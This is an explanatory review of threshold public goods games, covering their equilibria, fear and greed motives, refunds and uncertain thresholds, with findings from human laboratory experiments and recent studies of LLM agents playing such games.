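# How groups of AI agents behave in threshold public goods games

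## What a threshold public goods game is

In a threshold public goods game, a group gets a shared benefit only if its members contribute enough. Each member decides alone how much to give, if anything. If the contributions reach a set level, called the threshold, everyone in the group benefits, including members who gave nothing. If they fall short, no one benefits, and in the basic version the contributors do not get their money back. Many economists call the threshold the provision point, and psychologists often call these games "step-level" games.

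Many ordinary situations are roughly like this. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, mention votes in parliament, a large conference that needs several organisers, and a friend who needs help moving. Economists and psychologists have studied threshold public goods games in the laboratory since the 1980s, and since 2025 researchers have also tested LLM agents in them. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that receives the rules and history of a game and either chooses the moves or writes the strategy that chooses them.

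### The linear game

The threshold public goods game is a variation on the simpler linear public goods game. In the linear game, every player starts with some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by some factor and divides the result equally among all the players, regardless of how much each gave. The factor is larger than one but smaller than the number of players, so each dollar contributed returns more than a dollar to the group but less than a dollar to the contributor.

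Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three LLM agents play a version in which each either contributes 10 units or keeps them. A player's payoff in a round is

*r* × (total contributions) / 3 − own contribution,

where *r* is the multiplying factor. Take *r* = 2. One contribution of 10 becomes 20 in the pool, and each player receives 6.67 of it. The contributor is 3.33 worse off and the other two are each 6.67 better off. If all three contribute, each gains 10, and if none do, each gains nothing. So the group should want everyone to contribute, yet each player does 3.33 better by keeping the 10, no matter what the other two do. Enjoying the benefit while leaving its cost to others is free-riding, and in this game it always pays.

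Game theorists describe the likely end point of a game as a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The linear game has exactly one, in which nobody contributes. However, a meta-analysis of 27 studies, which the review *Aging and wisdom* cites, found that players gave 37.7% of their money on average, so the equilibria below may not predict what people do.

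### What the threshold changes

Abele and Stasser (2005), in *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, give an example in which three players have four units each and the pool pays out only if it holds at least nine. If the other two players have put in five between them, the third player's best reply is to give all four, which brings the pool to nine. If they have put in eight, one more unit is enough. If they have put in only three, the group cannot reach nine and the third player should give nothing. No single choice is best against everything the others might do, so the argument that solved the linear game does not work here.

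A contribution is pivotal if the group would miss the threshold without it. A pivotal contribution can be worth making for purely selfish reasons, which is never true of a contribution in the linear game. This gives the threshold game several equilibria. Nobody contributing is still an equilibrium, since one player's four units cannot reach nine. Any combination that adds up to exactly nine is also an equilibrium, as long as each player's benefit is worth more than their contribution. If anyone gave less, everyone would lose the benefit, and giving more would not increase it. The players could contribute 3, 3 and 3, for example, or 4, 4 and 1.

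The fair share is the threshold divided equally among the members, here three units, and Abele and Stasser report that people in such experiments usually give that amount, with little variation. They consider this a weakness of the design, because other influences on behaviour are harder to see when the rules point to an easy answer. They also doubt that most real dilemmas have a threshold. An overgrazed pasture, for example, gets worse with each extra cow, and no single cow ruins it. This second objection limits how far results from these games apply to resources that decline gradually. It is weaker for votes and team projects, where there is a minimum number.

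### Five players, three contributors

In a simple example, five players each choose whether to contribute a fixed amount, and the threshold is three contributors. Reaching it is worth *B* = 10 to each player, contributing costs *c* = 4, and contributions are not refunded if the group falls short. What a player earns from either choice depends on how many of the other four contribute. The probabilities in the table assume that each of those four contributes independently with probability 0.5.

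| Others who contribute | Probability | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.3125 | −4 | 0 |
| exactly 2 | 0.375 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.3125 | 6 | 10 |

The player's own decision changes the group's result only in the middle row. In the other two rows contributing costs 4 and achieves nothing. Contributing therefore pays only if

*B* × P(exactly two of the other four contribute) ≥ *c*.

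Here the left side is 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 and the right side is 4, so a self-interested player does slightly better by holding back. That player earns 3.125 on average, compared with 2.875 from contributing.

More trust in the others does not make contributing worthwhile. If each of them contributes with probability 0.7, the chance that exactly two do so falls to about 0.26, because three or four often will. The chance is also about 0.26 if the probability is 0.3, because then too few often will. In this example, the incentive to contribute is strongest when the others are as unpredictable as possible, but it is still slightly too weak.

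It would help players to know that their contribution is pivotal. Erev and Rapoport (1990), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, ran a game with this same structure, in which at least three of five players had to contribute. Groups did significantly better when players chose one after another than when they all chose at once. In *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (Bolle and Spiller, 2016), players chose simultaneously and met new partners every round. They still contributed more often after a round in which their own choice had been decisive, although that round didn't indicate what their new partners would do.

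### Fear and greed

The top and bottom rows of the table show two reasons not to contribute. In the top row, the contribution is wasted because too few others contribute. In the bottom row, enough others contribute already, so a player who kept the money would still have had the benefit. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, wrote of players who end up "suckered" and players who free ride. Psychologists came to call the two motives fear and greed. At a probability of 0.5, each reduces the expected value of contributing by 0.3125 × 4 = 1.25. Their total of 2.5 exceeds the expected gain of 0.375 × 6 = 2.25 from being pivotal.

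Dawes and colleagues tried to remove fear by refunding contributions if the effort failed and, separately, to remove greed by making everyone pay if it succeeded. Across three replications, the refund did no better than the ordinary game, while the compulsory payment raised contributions significantly. They had expected this because they thought the refund could backfire, since a player who believes it will persuade others to contribute has more reason to free-ride.

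Compulsory payment does not have that problem. Under such a rule, holding back in the bottom row earns 6 instead of 10, the same as contributing. At a probability of 0.5, contributing is now ahead by 1.0. If players expect 0.7, it is ahead by about 1.25, so confidence in the group's success strengthens the incentive to contribute. Dawes and colleagues found only "some support" for the idea that the refund undermines itself in what their subjects expected of each other, and they thought that differences in motivation also played a part.

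Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, had 12 groups of five play three versions of the three-contributor game: one with both motives present, one without fear and one without greed. Both motives reduced contributions, and greed reduced them more. The results of the two experiments agree, though the relative strength of the motives probably depends on what players expect others to do. If each of the others contributes with probability 0.3, a contribution is wasted about 65% of the time and superfluous only 8% of the time, so fear gives a careful player a much stronger reason not to contribute than greed does.

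### The equilibria

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, worked out the equilibria of the game with fixed contributions, starting with those in which every player makes a definite choice. The five-player example has eleven of these. In one, nobody contributes. In each of the other ten, a different set of three players contributes. Each contributor is pivotal and would drop from 6 to 0 by withdrawing, while each of the other two players would drop from 10 to 6 by joining. With four or five contributors, any of them could save 4 by withdrawing, so neither case is an equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that it is always an equilibrium for exactly the efficient number to contribute, with or without a refund. McBride (2003) notes that inefficient equilibria can also exist.

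So the good outcome can sustain itself once the group reaches it. Reaching it is hard because any of ten different trios could meet the threshold, and every player would prefer to be one of the two who contribute nothing. If the players are identical and cannot talk, the rules don't determine which three should contribute.

For this reason theorists also study symmetric equilibria, in which every player contributes with the same probability *p*. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, set out this part of the analysis. Let *n* be the number of players and *k* the number of contributors that the group needs. The chance that a player is pivotal is the chance that exactly *k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 contribute:

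C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*),

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) counts the ways to choose *k* − 1 people from *n* − 1. Players will only leave their choice to chance if both options are worth the same to them, which means that this probability has to equal *c*/*B*. When the group needs more than one contributor but not all of its members, the pivotal chance starts at zero, rises to a peak at *p* = (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) and returns to zero.

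The symmetric equilibria then depend on how *c*/*B* compares with the peak. In the example, the pivotal chance is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which peaks at 0.375 when *p* = 0.5. The cost is 0.4 of the benefit, which is above the peak, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

At the slightly lower cost of *c* = 3, there are two more symmetric equilibria, at *p* ≈ 0.34 and *p* ≈ 0.66. The lower one is a tipping point. If players contribute a little more often than that, contributing becomes worthwhile and the contribution rate rises towards 0.66. Otherwise, it falls to zero. Because players can't agree on who will contribute, even at 0.66 the group reaches its threshold only about 78% of the time, and it sometimes has more contributors than it needs.

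Other small changes to the game also affect the results. With the original cost of 4 and benefit of 10, but only four players and three contributors needed, Spiller and Bolle calculate a symmetric equilibrium in which each player contributes with probability 0.78. Adding a fifth player removes this equilibrium. They count 31 equilibria in the four-player game: five in which everyone makes a definite choice, two in which everyone randomises, and 24 in which some players make a definite choice and others randomise.

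With so many equilibria, experiments are needed to find out which ones people play. Bolle and Spiller tested four-player groups with this ratio of cost to benefit. When the group needed three contributors, people contributed 61% to 63% of the time, which is below the equilibrium probability of 0.78 but far above zero. Over all their games, the better symmetric equilibrium accounted for about half of the behaviour in the later rounds. The efficient arrangement, with exactly the right people contributing, accounted for almost none, which is not so surprising when partners change every round and nobody can settle into a role. In their 2017 paper, they concluded that no theory with identical players could describe the results. The equilibria are probably best read as a list of outcomes a group could settle into.

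### Three related games

Several other games share the threshold but change who gets the benefit or what failure costs.

In an N-player stag hunt, only contributors share the project's reward. If only contributors received the 10 in the five-player example, holding back would always earn zero, so greed would no longer be a reason to hold back. Fear would remain a reason, but contributing would be the better choice once each of the others contributed with a probability of about one third. The game has two equilibria in which no player randomizes, one where everyone contributes and one where nobody does. Bolle and Spiller use the name in another common sense, for a game in which all members have to contribute. Free-riding is impossible there too, but because a single missing contribution makes the project fail.

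The volunteer's dilemma is a threshold game in which one contributor is enough. Bolle and Spiller's example is an empty toner cartridge in a shared printer. Somebody has to lose time and get dirty hands replacing it, and then everyone can print. One contribution always meets the threshold, so players have no fear of contributing in vain, and their only reason to hold back is the hope that someone else will do it. "Nobody contributes" is no longer an equilibrium, because any one player would do better by contributing.

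The collective-risk game replaces the prize with a threatened loss. Researchers first used it to study decisions about climate change. In the version in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. The threshold is 120, so the fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If the group reaches it, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with a known probability. Unusually, the value of reaching the threshold depends on that probability. If it is zero, the savings are not at risk and contributing is a pure loss.

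| Game | What the group needs | Who benefits from success | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic threshold game | A set number or total | Everyone | The contributions, and the missed benefit |
| N-player stag hunt | A set number, sometimes all | Contributors only | The contributions, and the missed reward |
| Volunteer's dilemma | One contributor | Everyone | The missed benefit (nobody has paid) |
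| Collective-risk game | A total, often over several rounds | Everyone keeps their savings | The contributions, and possibly all savings |

Papers don't name these games consistently. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls its game a collective risk dilemma, but a group that misses the threshold only goes without a fixed reward, and there is no lottery in which its members could lose their savings. Strategically, it is the basic threshold game.

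### How a language model plays

Researchers turn a language model into a player in two main ways. The more common one is to ask it for every move. In the 2025 experiments of Huynh and colleagues, a program writes a separate prompt for each player in each round. The prompt contains the rules, some worked examples of payoffs, the round number and a record of everyone's moves so far. The model replies in text, and the program reads the reply as either "Contribute" or "Keep". Once it has all the moves, the program calculates the payoffs, adds the round to the record and starts the next one. Huynh and colleagues repeated every condition ten times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

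Small choices in the prompt can matter a good deal. In the collective-risk experiment, the standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account" and states that the group "must" reach its target. It hints twice at an equal split but does not tell the player what to aim for. It also omits the running total, so an agent has to add up past contributions to work out how close the group is. A high contribution under such a prompt could come from weighing the risk, or from dividing 120 by six players and ten rounds and contributing the result. A contribution to a pool that is already full could be an arithmetic error.

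Willis and colleagues use the other method. They tell a model to be either selfish or collectively minded, ask it to describe a strategy in ordinary language, and then ask it to turn the description into computer code. The code plays all 20 rounds, and it receives only the number of players who contributed in previous rounds, not their identities. The model is queried only to create the strategy, not for every move, which makes groups of hundreds practical, and a person can read the strategy before it is used. They collected 9,216 strategies from three models over three games. The drawback is that the code can react to other players only in ways the model wrote into it beforehand, so results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

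Many experiments use self-play, in which copies of one model fill every position. Each copy gets its own prompt and answers without seeing the others' reasoning. Self-play is cheap and easy to interpret, but Huynh and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that it hides why agents contribute what they do. Six agents that each weigh the stakes and settle on the fair share produce the same record as six agents that contribute the fair share out of habit. Telling them apart requires changing the stakes or the other players.

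### Success rate and welfare

The simplest measure of a group's performance is its success rate, the share of games in which it reaches the threshold. The success rate doesn't account for how much members contributed, but welfare, the sum of all members' payoffs, does. In the five-player example, groups with three and five contributors both succeed, but welfare is 50 − 12 = 38 with three and 50 − 20 = 30 with five. When a group fails, each contribution lowers welfare, from 0 with no contributors to −8 with two.

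In the 2026 collective-risk experiment, success rate and welfare ranked the models differently. In self-play, groups of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of xAI's Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every one of their 110 games. The Gemini agents kept an expected 20.0 units each, but the Grok agents kept only 5.0 because they went on contributing after the pool was full. Grok 4.20 therefore tied for the highest success rate but had the lowest welfare of the five models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached the target in only 2% of its games, yet its agents kept an expected 10.9 units each, more than twice as much as Grok 4.20's. These figures are averages over eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty, and missing the target does little harm at the low levels.

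Willis and colleagues rescale welfare so that 1 is the best total a group could achieve and 0 the worst. In their threshold game, a player who holds back keeps 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes. The total is highest when exactly half contribute and lowest when the group is one contributor short of half. A group in which nobody contributes therefore scores about 0.14 with four players and about 0.24 with 64, so a positive score does not necessarily indicate cooperation.

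## The threshold itself: its height, its reward and whether it is known

The designer of a threshold game chooses how high the threshold is, how much the group gains by reaching it, and what the players know about it. Each choice changes what a player must believe about the others for contributing to make sense.

### Height

The effect of the threshold's height is easiest to see in a stag hunt, where nobody can free-ride. Suppose five players each decide whether to join a project. A player who joins gets 4 if enough players join and 0 otherwise, while a player who stays out gets 2 either way. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on false reports, uses these payoffs and gives the condition for joining. If *S* is the probability that enough of the others join, joining gives 4*S* on average, so it is at least as good as staying out when *S* is one half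 or more.

The required *S* is the same at every height, but a higher threshold demands more confidence in each of the other players. If the group needs three joiners, then at least two of the other four have to join. If each of them joins independently with probability *q*, the chance of that is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³,

which reaches one half at *q* ≈ 0.39. If the group needs four joiners, *q* has to be about 0.61. If it needs all five, *S* is simply *q*⁴, and *q* has to be about 0.84. So a player who thinks that each of the others is 80% likely to join should join when the group needs four, because the chance of success is 82%. The same player should stay out when it needs five, because the chance is only 41%.

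Liu and colleagues treat independent choices as an approximation, which could be a poor one for self-play. At the other extreme, if the four other players are copies of one model that always make the same choice as each other, either all four join or none do, and the cutoff is 0.5 for any threshold from two to five. Requiring everyone to join should therefore be less of an obstacle for identical agents, provided they take their similarity into account.

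The threshold's height has a different effect in the basic threshold game, where greed matters as well as fear. The last column of this table shows the results of the pivotal-chance formula for the earlier example, in which each of five players gains 10 if the group succeeds and pays 4 to contribute.

| Contributors needed | Stag hunt: joining pays if each of the others joins with probability | Basic game: contributing pays if each of the others contributes with probability |
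|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.20 or less |
| 2 | 0.16 or more | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.39 or more | none |
| 4 | 0.61 or more | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.84 or more | 0.80 or more |

In the stag hunt, each increase in the threshold makes joining harder to justify. In the basic game, contributing is hardest to justify at the middle threshold, where it isn't worthwhile however confident a player is in the others. With a threshold of four, it is worthwhile only within a narrow range of confidence. When all five must contribute, a player needs a lot of confidence in the others, but free-riding is impossible, so the case for contributing gets stronger as that confidence grows.

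There is little evidence on how LLM agents respond to the height of the threshold. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old Alibaba model, play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. An agent that joined earned 20 if enough others did too and 0 otherwise, while one that stayed out earned 12. In short pilot runs, the agents coordinated trivially unless all ten had to join, so the main experiment required all ten. If the others choose independently, joining under this rule makes sense only for a player who is at least about 94% sure that each of them will join. Yet even when the agents saw only their own past and a summary of the group's last result, they earned about 81% of the maximum (with later rounds counting slightly less), compared with the 60% they would have earned by always staying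 out.

The agents may have been following a hint, because the prompt included the statement that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on joining. The pilots were also meant to find a usable game, not to measure the effect of the threshold's height. Liu and colleagues varied the threshold systematically, but they altered the moves of at least one agent in each group of three or five, so their results don't isolate the effect of height either.

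### Reward

Economists often describe the reward in a threshold game by its step return, which is the group's total benefit from success divided by the threshold. Suppose five players must contribute a total of 30 tokens to succeed, and success is worth 12 tokens to each. The total benefit is 60 tokens, so the step return is 2. If they contribute equally, each gives a fair share of 6 tokens and receives 12. With a step return below 1, the group would have to contribute more than it would get back.

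If the threshold rises from 30 to 40 and the benefit stays the same, the step return falls from 2 to 1.5. So if the success rate falls in an experiment that raises only the threshold, the cause could be either the higher threshold or the lower return.

A larger reward lowers the confidence in success that a player needs before joining. If successful joining in the stag hunt paid 8 instead of 4, joining would make sense once the chance of success reached one quarter. Each of the others would then need to join with a probability of at least 0.24, down from 0.39, when the group needs three joiners, and at least 0.71, down from 0.84, when it needs all five. Doubling the benefit makes a bigger difference in the basic game with three contributors needed. Contributing never pays when the benefit is 10, but at 20 it pays whenever each of the others contributes with a probability between 0.24 and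 0.76.

Economists who compared threshold games with low, medium and high step returns found that people contributed more when the step return was higher. People also contribute more in the linear game when each dollar they contribute returns more to them. But a group can contribute more and still fall short of the threshold, and in laboratory experiments groups have typically reached it only about 40% to 60% of the time.

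### With and without a threshold

In theory, the extra equilibria that a threshold creates should help groups provide a public good. *Voluntary Contribution Games* (Bagnoli and McKee, 1991) tested this under favourable conditions. Players knew the threshold, each other's incomes and how much each player valued the good, and they got their money back if the group fell short. The results supported the prediction that such groups would reach efficient outcomes.

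It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the threshold. The refund meant nobody could lose money on a failed project, and the players had all the information they needed to work out which contributions would be worthwhile for each player. Groups without these advantages may do worse.

One drawback of a threshold is that near misses produce nothing. In the three-player linear game with a multiplying factor of 2, two contributions of 10 still give everyone 13.33. If the same pool paid out only when all three players contributed, those two contributions would produce nothing. Whether a threshold helps on balance depends on how often it leads enough players to contribute, and on how much a group that falls short would have produced without it.

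### Why an exact threshold helps

Players may know that a threshold exists without knowing where it is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg reported an experiment modelled on climate change in which uncertainty about the threshold's location stopped groups from cooperating, but uncertainty about how bad it would be to miss the threshold did not.

An uncertain loss does not make the target uncertain. If players know that the group needs exactly 150 units, they can aim for that total, and each can see that falling even one unit short would be costly.

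Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Each extra unit in that range raises the chance of success by one percentage point. A player who holds back a unit keeps all of it but bears only a small part of the added risk of failure, so the temptation to free-ride returns.

In a second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculated how much of this uncertainty a group should be able to tolerate. Groups of ten bought chips for a common pool. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1.00. Every chip returned €0.05 to each group member, so an expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 net. If the group missed the threshold, every player lost €15.

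When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip within that range reduces each player's expected loss by €15/*R*. Buying an expensive chip is then worthwhile for the buyer only if

15/*R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

With a range of 10 chips, each chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €1.50, which is more than the chip costs. If everyone else pays their share of the highest possible threshold, a self-interested player should do so too. With a range of 20, each chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by only €0.75, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy any. The group would still gain from each chip, because it reduces the ten players' expected losses by €7.50 in total.

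Barrett and Dannenberg tested five versions with 500 students, with ten groups for each version. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then made one contribution decision. The midpoint was always 150.

| Threshold | Reduction in the buyer's expected loss per chip | Results of the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
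| 150 exactly | €15 if pivotal, otherwise nothing | 8 reached it | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 were certain to succeed, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None had any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None had any chance | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 1 had a 7% chance, and 9 had none | 18% |

Results drop sharply between the second and third rows, as the theory predicts. The total that guarantees success rises only from 155 to 160, yet all ten groups in the third row failed to reach even 140. Players in the last three versions still contributed, although the theory predicts that purely self-interested people would give nothing. As the range widened, more of them gave either nothing or just their ten cheap chips. Ten players who each give ten chips reach a total of only 100, so these contributions made almost no difference to the outcome.

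### Uncertainty over several rounds

The players in that experiment made a single decision that counted, after five practice rounds. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied a ten-round collective-risk game in which players could see how much the others had given and respond. Players in groups of six started with $40 each and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed its threshold. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120, and ten others knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

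Groups contributed $119 on average when they knew the threshold and $101.40 when they didn't. The average was only 15% lower, but the share of groups that contributed at least $120 fell from 90% to 30%. Small differences in contributions can have a large effect on success when many groups finish close to the threshold.

Not all of this fall was a failure to cooperate. The threshold could be as high as $240, so the players could guarantee success only by contributing all their money, which would have left them nothing to protect. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for the group was about $107, which gave it a 44% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups' average was close to this total and far above the $11.42 predicted for self-interested players. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 experiment, by contrast, the group always did best by contributing enough to meet the highest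 possible threshold, so failures there are better evidence of free-riding.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better information could help a group partway through the game. In two further versions, players started with the $0 to $240 range and unexpectedly learned before round 6 that it was narrower. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had little effect, with 40% of groups giving at least $120. When the new range was $108 to $132, average contributions rose to $124.20 and 70% of groups gave at least $120. That was more than twice the rate without the new information, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference was not statistically significant. Just 20% of groups reached the $132 that guaranteed safety, even though each player's fair share was only $22.

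Even an uncertain threshold probably leads to more cooperation than no threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier research that found this among people.

### LLM agents and uncertain thresholds

No experiment appears to have had LLM agents play the same game with known and unknown thresholds. Ilami and Heydari hid the threshold in another of their games, in which ten agents could each contribute up to 20 tokens per round towards a total of 800. But after each round the agents learned how many tokens they still needed. They therefore had an exact target from the second round on, which makes the game a weak test of uncertainty.

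In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) changed the threshold during the game and gave the agents contradictory rumours about it. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama-2. For groups of five, the threshold started at 30 and moved up or down by 5 or 10 at random intervals. One analyst might warn of a rise to 40 while another insisted that it would stay at 30. When the agents discussed the situation and then each chose a contribution, they met the threshold in 92% of rounds if changes were rare and 87% if they were frequent. When they had to vote on a single contribution for everyone, they met it in 81% of rounds if changes were rare and 71% if they were frequent.

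These declines are much smaller than the collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, but the games were very different. The benefit was usually 100, so success gave each of the five agents 20. Covering a threshold of 40 cost each agent 8, or 16 in a version with higher costs, so paying for the worst case was still worthwhile. Wu and Ito also instructed some agents, as part of their roles, to put meeting the threshold first. Because the benefit sometimes changed along with the threshold, the results don't isolate the effect of uncertainty about the threshold.

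Barrett and Dannenberg's five versions would make a good test for LLM agents. An agent that knows the threshold can divide it by the number of players, and an agent that knows only a range might divide the midpoint instead. Ten such agents would buy 15 chips each in every version, and would fail about half the time when the threshold was uncertain. Agents that weighed their own costs and expected the others to do the same could together buy the full 155 chips in the second version, but would buy none in the last three.

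## Refunds, rebates and refund bonuses

A threshold game also needs rules for money that buys nothing. If the group falls short of the threshold, a refund returns everyone's contribution, and a refund bonus pays contributors an extra amount on top. If the group gives more than the threshold, a rebate returns the excess or spends it on something the members value. Economists also call a refund a money-back guarantee, and they call a fundraising campaign that promises one an assurance contract. Most crowdfunding of public projects works this way.

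### What each rule changes

In the five-player game, with three contributors needed, a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, a refund means that a contributor pays only if the project succeeds, which requires at least two of the other four to contribute. Contributing then pays if

*B* × P(exactly two others contribute) ≥ *c* × P(two or more others contribute).

A refund removes the risk of losing a contribution if the group fails, but agents still have an incentive to free-ride. If each of the others contributes with probability 0.2, the refund raises the average gain from contributing rather than holding back from −2.46 to +0.81. If the probability is 0.8, the group will almost certainly succeed and the refund will rarely matter, so the gain rises only from −2.46 to −2.36.

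A refund bonus of *b* adds *b* × P(fewer than two others contribute) to the gain. The table compares these rules with a proportional rebate and with the compulsory payment that Dawes and colleagues tested against a refund. Under the proportional rebate, contributors share any excess over 12, so each pays 3 if four contribute and 2.40 if all five do.

| Rule | Gain if others contribute with probability 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
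|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | −2.46 | −0.25 | −2.46 |
| Refund | +0.81 | +1.00 | −2.36 |
| Refund and a bonus of 1 | +1.63 | +1.31 | −2.33 |
| Proportional rebate, no refund | −2.44 | +0.10 | −1.40 |
| Compulsory payment, no refund | −2.36 | +1.00 | +0.81 |

The bonus matters most when failure is likely. The rebate helps most when success is likely, because it makes an unnecessary contribution cheaper, but free-riders still pay nothing. A refund gives pessimists a reason to contribute, while compulsory payment gives optimists one. In the refund row, the gain from contributing falls from +1.00 to −2.36 if the refund raises the probability that players expect from 0.5 to 0.8. Dawes and colleagues suspected that a refund could backfire in this way.

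With a refund, a player expects to earn more by contributing than by not contributing if each of the others contributes with a probability below about 0.62. There is a symmetric equilibrium at that probability, where the group reaches the threshold about 71% of the time. Without the refund, the only symmetric equilibrium at these payoffs is for nobody to contribute.

Adding a bonus of 1 moves the better equilibrium only slightly, to about 0.63, but it eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. That equilibrium exists with a refund alone because a lone contributor just gets the 4 back and gains nothing, whereas with the bonus a lone contributor earns 1.

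A refund can also raise welfare without changing the success rate. When a project fails, two contributors lose a total of 8 in the basic game but nothing with a refund.

### Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem

In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Bagnoli and Lipman proved that a refund is enough to get a worthwhile good supplied under certain assumptions, including that players can contribute any amount and all know how much the good is worth to each of them.

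Even with a refund, the game has many Nash equilibria in which the group falls short. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) explain in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* that Bagnoli and Lipman excluded these by adding two requirements. First, players must not use a dominated strategy, which is one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as contributing more than the good is worth to them. Second, the equilibrium must still hold when there is a tiny chance that players make mistakes. Only equilibria in which contributions add up to exactly the threshold meet both requirements.

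Suppose nobody in the five-player game intends to contribute, but each of a player's four opponents does so by accident 1% of the time. Without a refund, the player loses 3.99 on average by contributing. With a refund, the player gains about 0.0035, because they pay only in the rare cases where the project succeeds, and in most of those cases it would have failed without their contribution. So with a refund and a small chance of mistakes, a perfectly rational player would contribute, and "nobody contributes" fails the test. But the incentive is so small that real players might ignore it.

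The assumption about information is also hard to meet in practice. An experimenter can tell players what the good is worth to each of them, but a charity usually doesn't know this about its donors, and the donors don't know it about each other.

### Experiments with refunds

Dawes and colleagues found no significant benefit from a refund, but most later experiments found one. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) note in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* that even the Dawes result was in the same direction.

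The most informative laboratory study is probably Cadsby and Maynes's, because it varied the refund, the threshold and the reward separately. In each of 45 sessions, a group of ten students played for 14 or 25 rounds, and each student received 10 tokens per round. The table shows some of the 25-round groups in which players could give any amount. Each row is one group, and the reward is what each player received if the group succeeded.

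| Threshold | Reward | Refund | Average total, rounds 1–5 | Average total, rounds 21–25 | Rounds in which the group succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | No | 39.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | No | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 7.5 | Yes | 45.5 | 49.2 | 7 |
| 75 | 10 | No | 35.6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 75 | 10 | Yes | 67.1 | 73.8 | 2 |
| 75 | 10 | Yes | 67.1 | 65.9 | 3 |
| 75 | 32.5 | No | 51.7 | 3.6 | 4 |
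| 75 | 32.5 | Yes | 71.4 | 75.7 | 9 |

Across all sessions, a refund raised contributions in the last five rounds by about 60 tokens when the threshold was 75 and by about 24 when it was 50. At a threshold of 25, the effect was small and not statistically significant. This makes sense, since a low threshold puts less of each player's money at risk. Only seven sessions used the threshold of 75, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

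The refund raised contributions much more than it raised success. With a threshold of 75 and a reward of 10, the two groups with a refund gave far more than the one without, yet they succeeded about as rarely. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that a refund doesn't stop players from trying to give a little less than the others. In the basic game, others respond by giving nothing because they fear losing their money. With a refund, they can keep trying to reach the threshold without that risk, so the total stays just below it. Larger rewards turned more of these near misses into successes.

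In several groups, much of the refund's benefit came from preventing this collapse. One group without a refund started out giving 39 tokens, not far below the 45.5 given by the group with a refund, but was giving almost nothing by the end. A refund might therefore help less when a group plays only once.

Refunds also helped when players had to give all 10 tokens or none. At a threshold of 50 and rewards of 11 to 30, all-or-nothing groups succeeded in 22 of 75 rounds with a refund and 9 of 139 without one.

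Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker had already tested refunds in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989). By Cadsby and Maynes's account, a refund greatly improved results at the medium threshold and especially at the high one. Without a refund, the height of the threshold made no difference in later rounds. A higher threshold may still have increased the risk, because each player's net gain from just meeting the threshold also rose with its height, from 5.4 to 10.8 to 12.4, and the larger reward could have cancelled out the larger risk. When Cadsby and Maynes held the net gain constant, a higher threshold reduced success without a refund and had no significant effect with one.

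List and Lucking-Reiley tested a refund on real donors. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a university research centre, asking each of six groups of 500 to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told the groups that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money, and promised three of the groups a refund if the group missed its target. The three groups with a refund gave $3,017 in total, 21% more than the $2,492 from the other three. The number of donors was almost the same (91 and 92), so the difference came from larger gifts.

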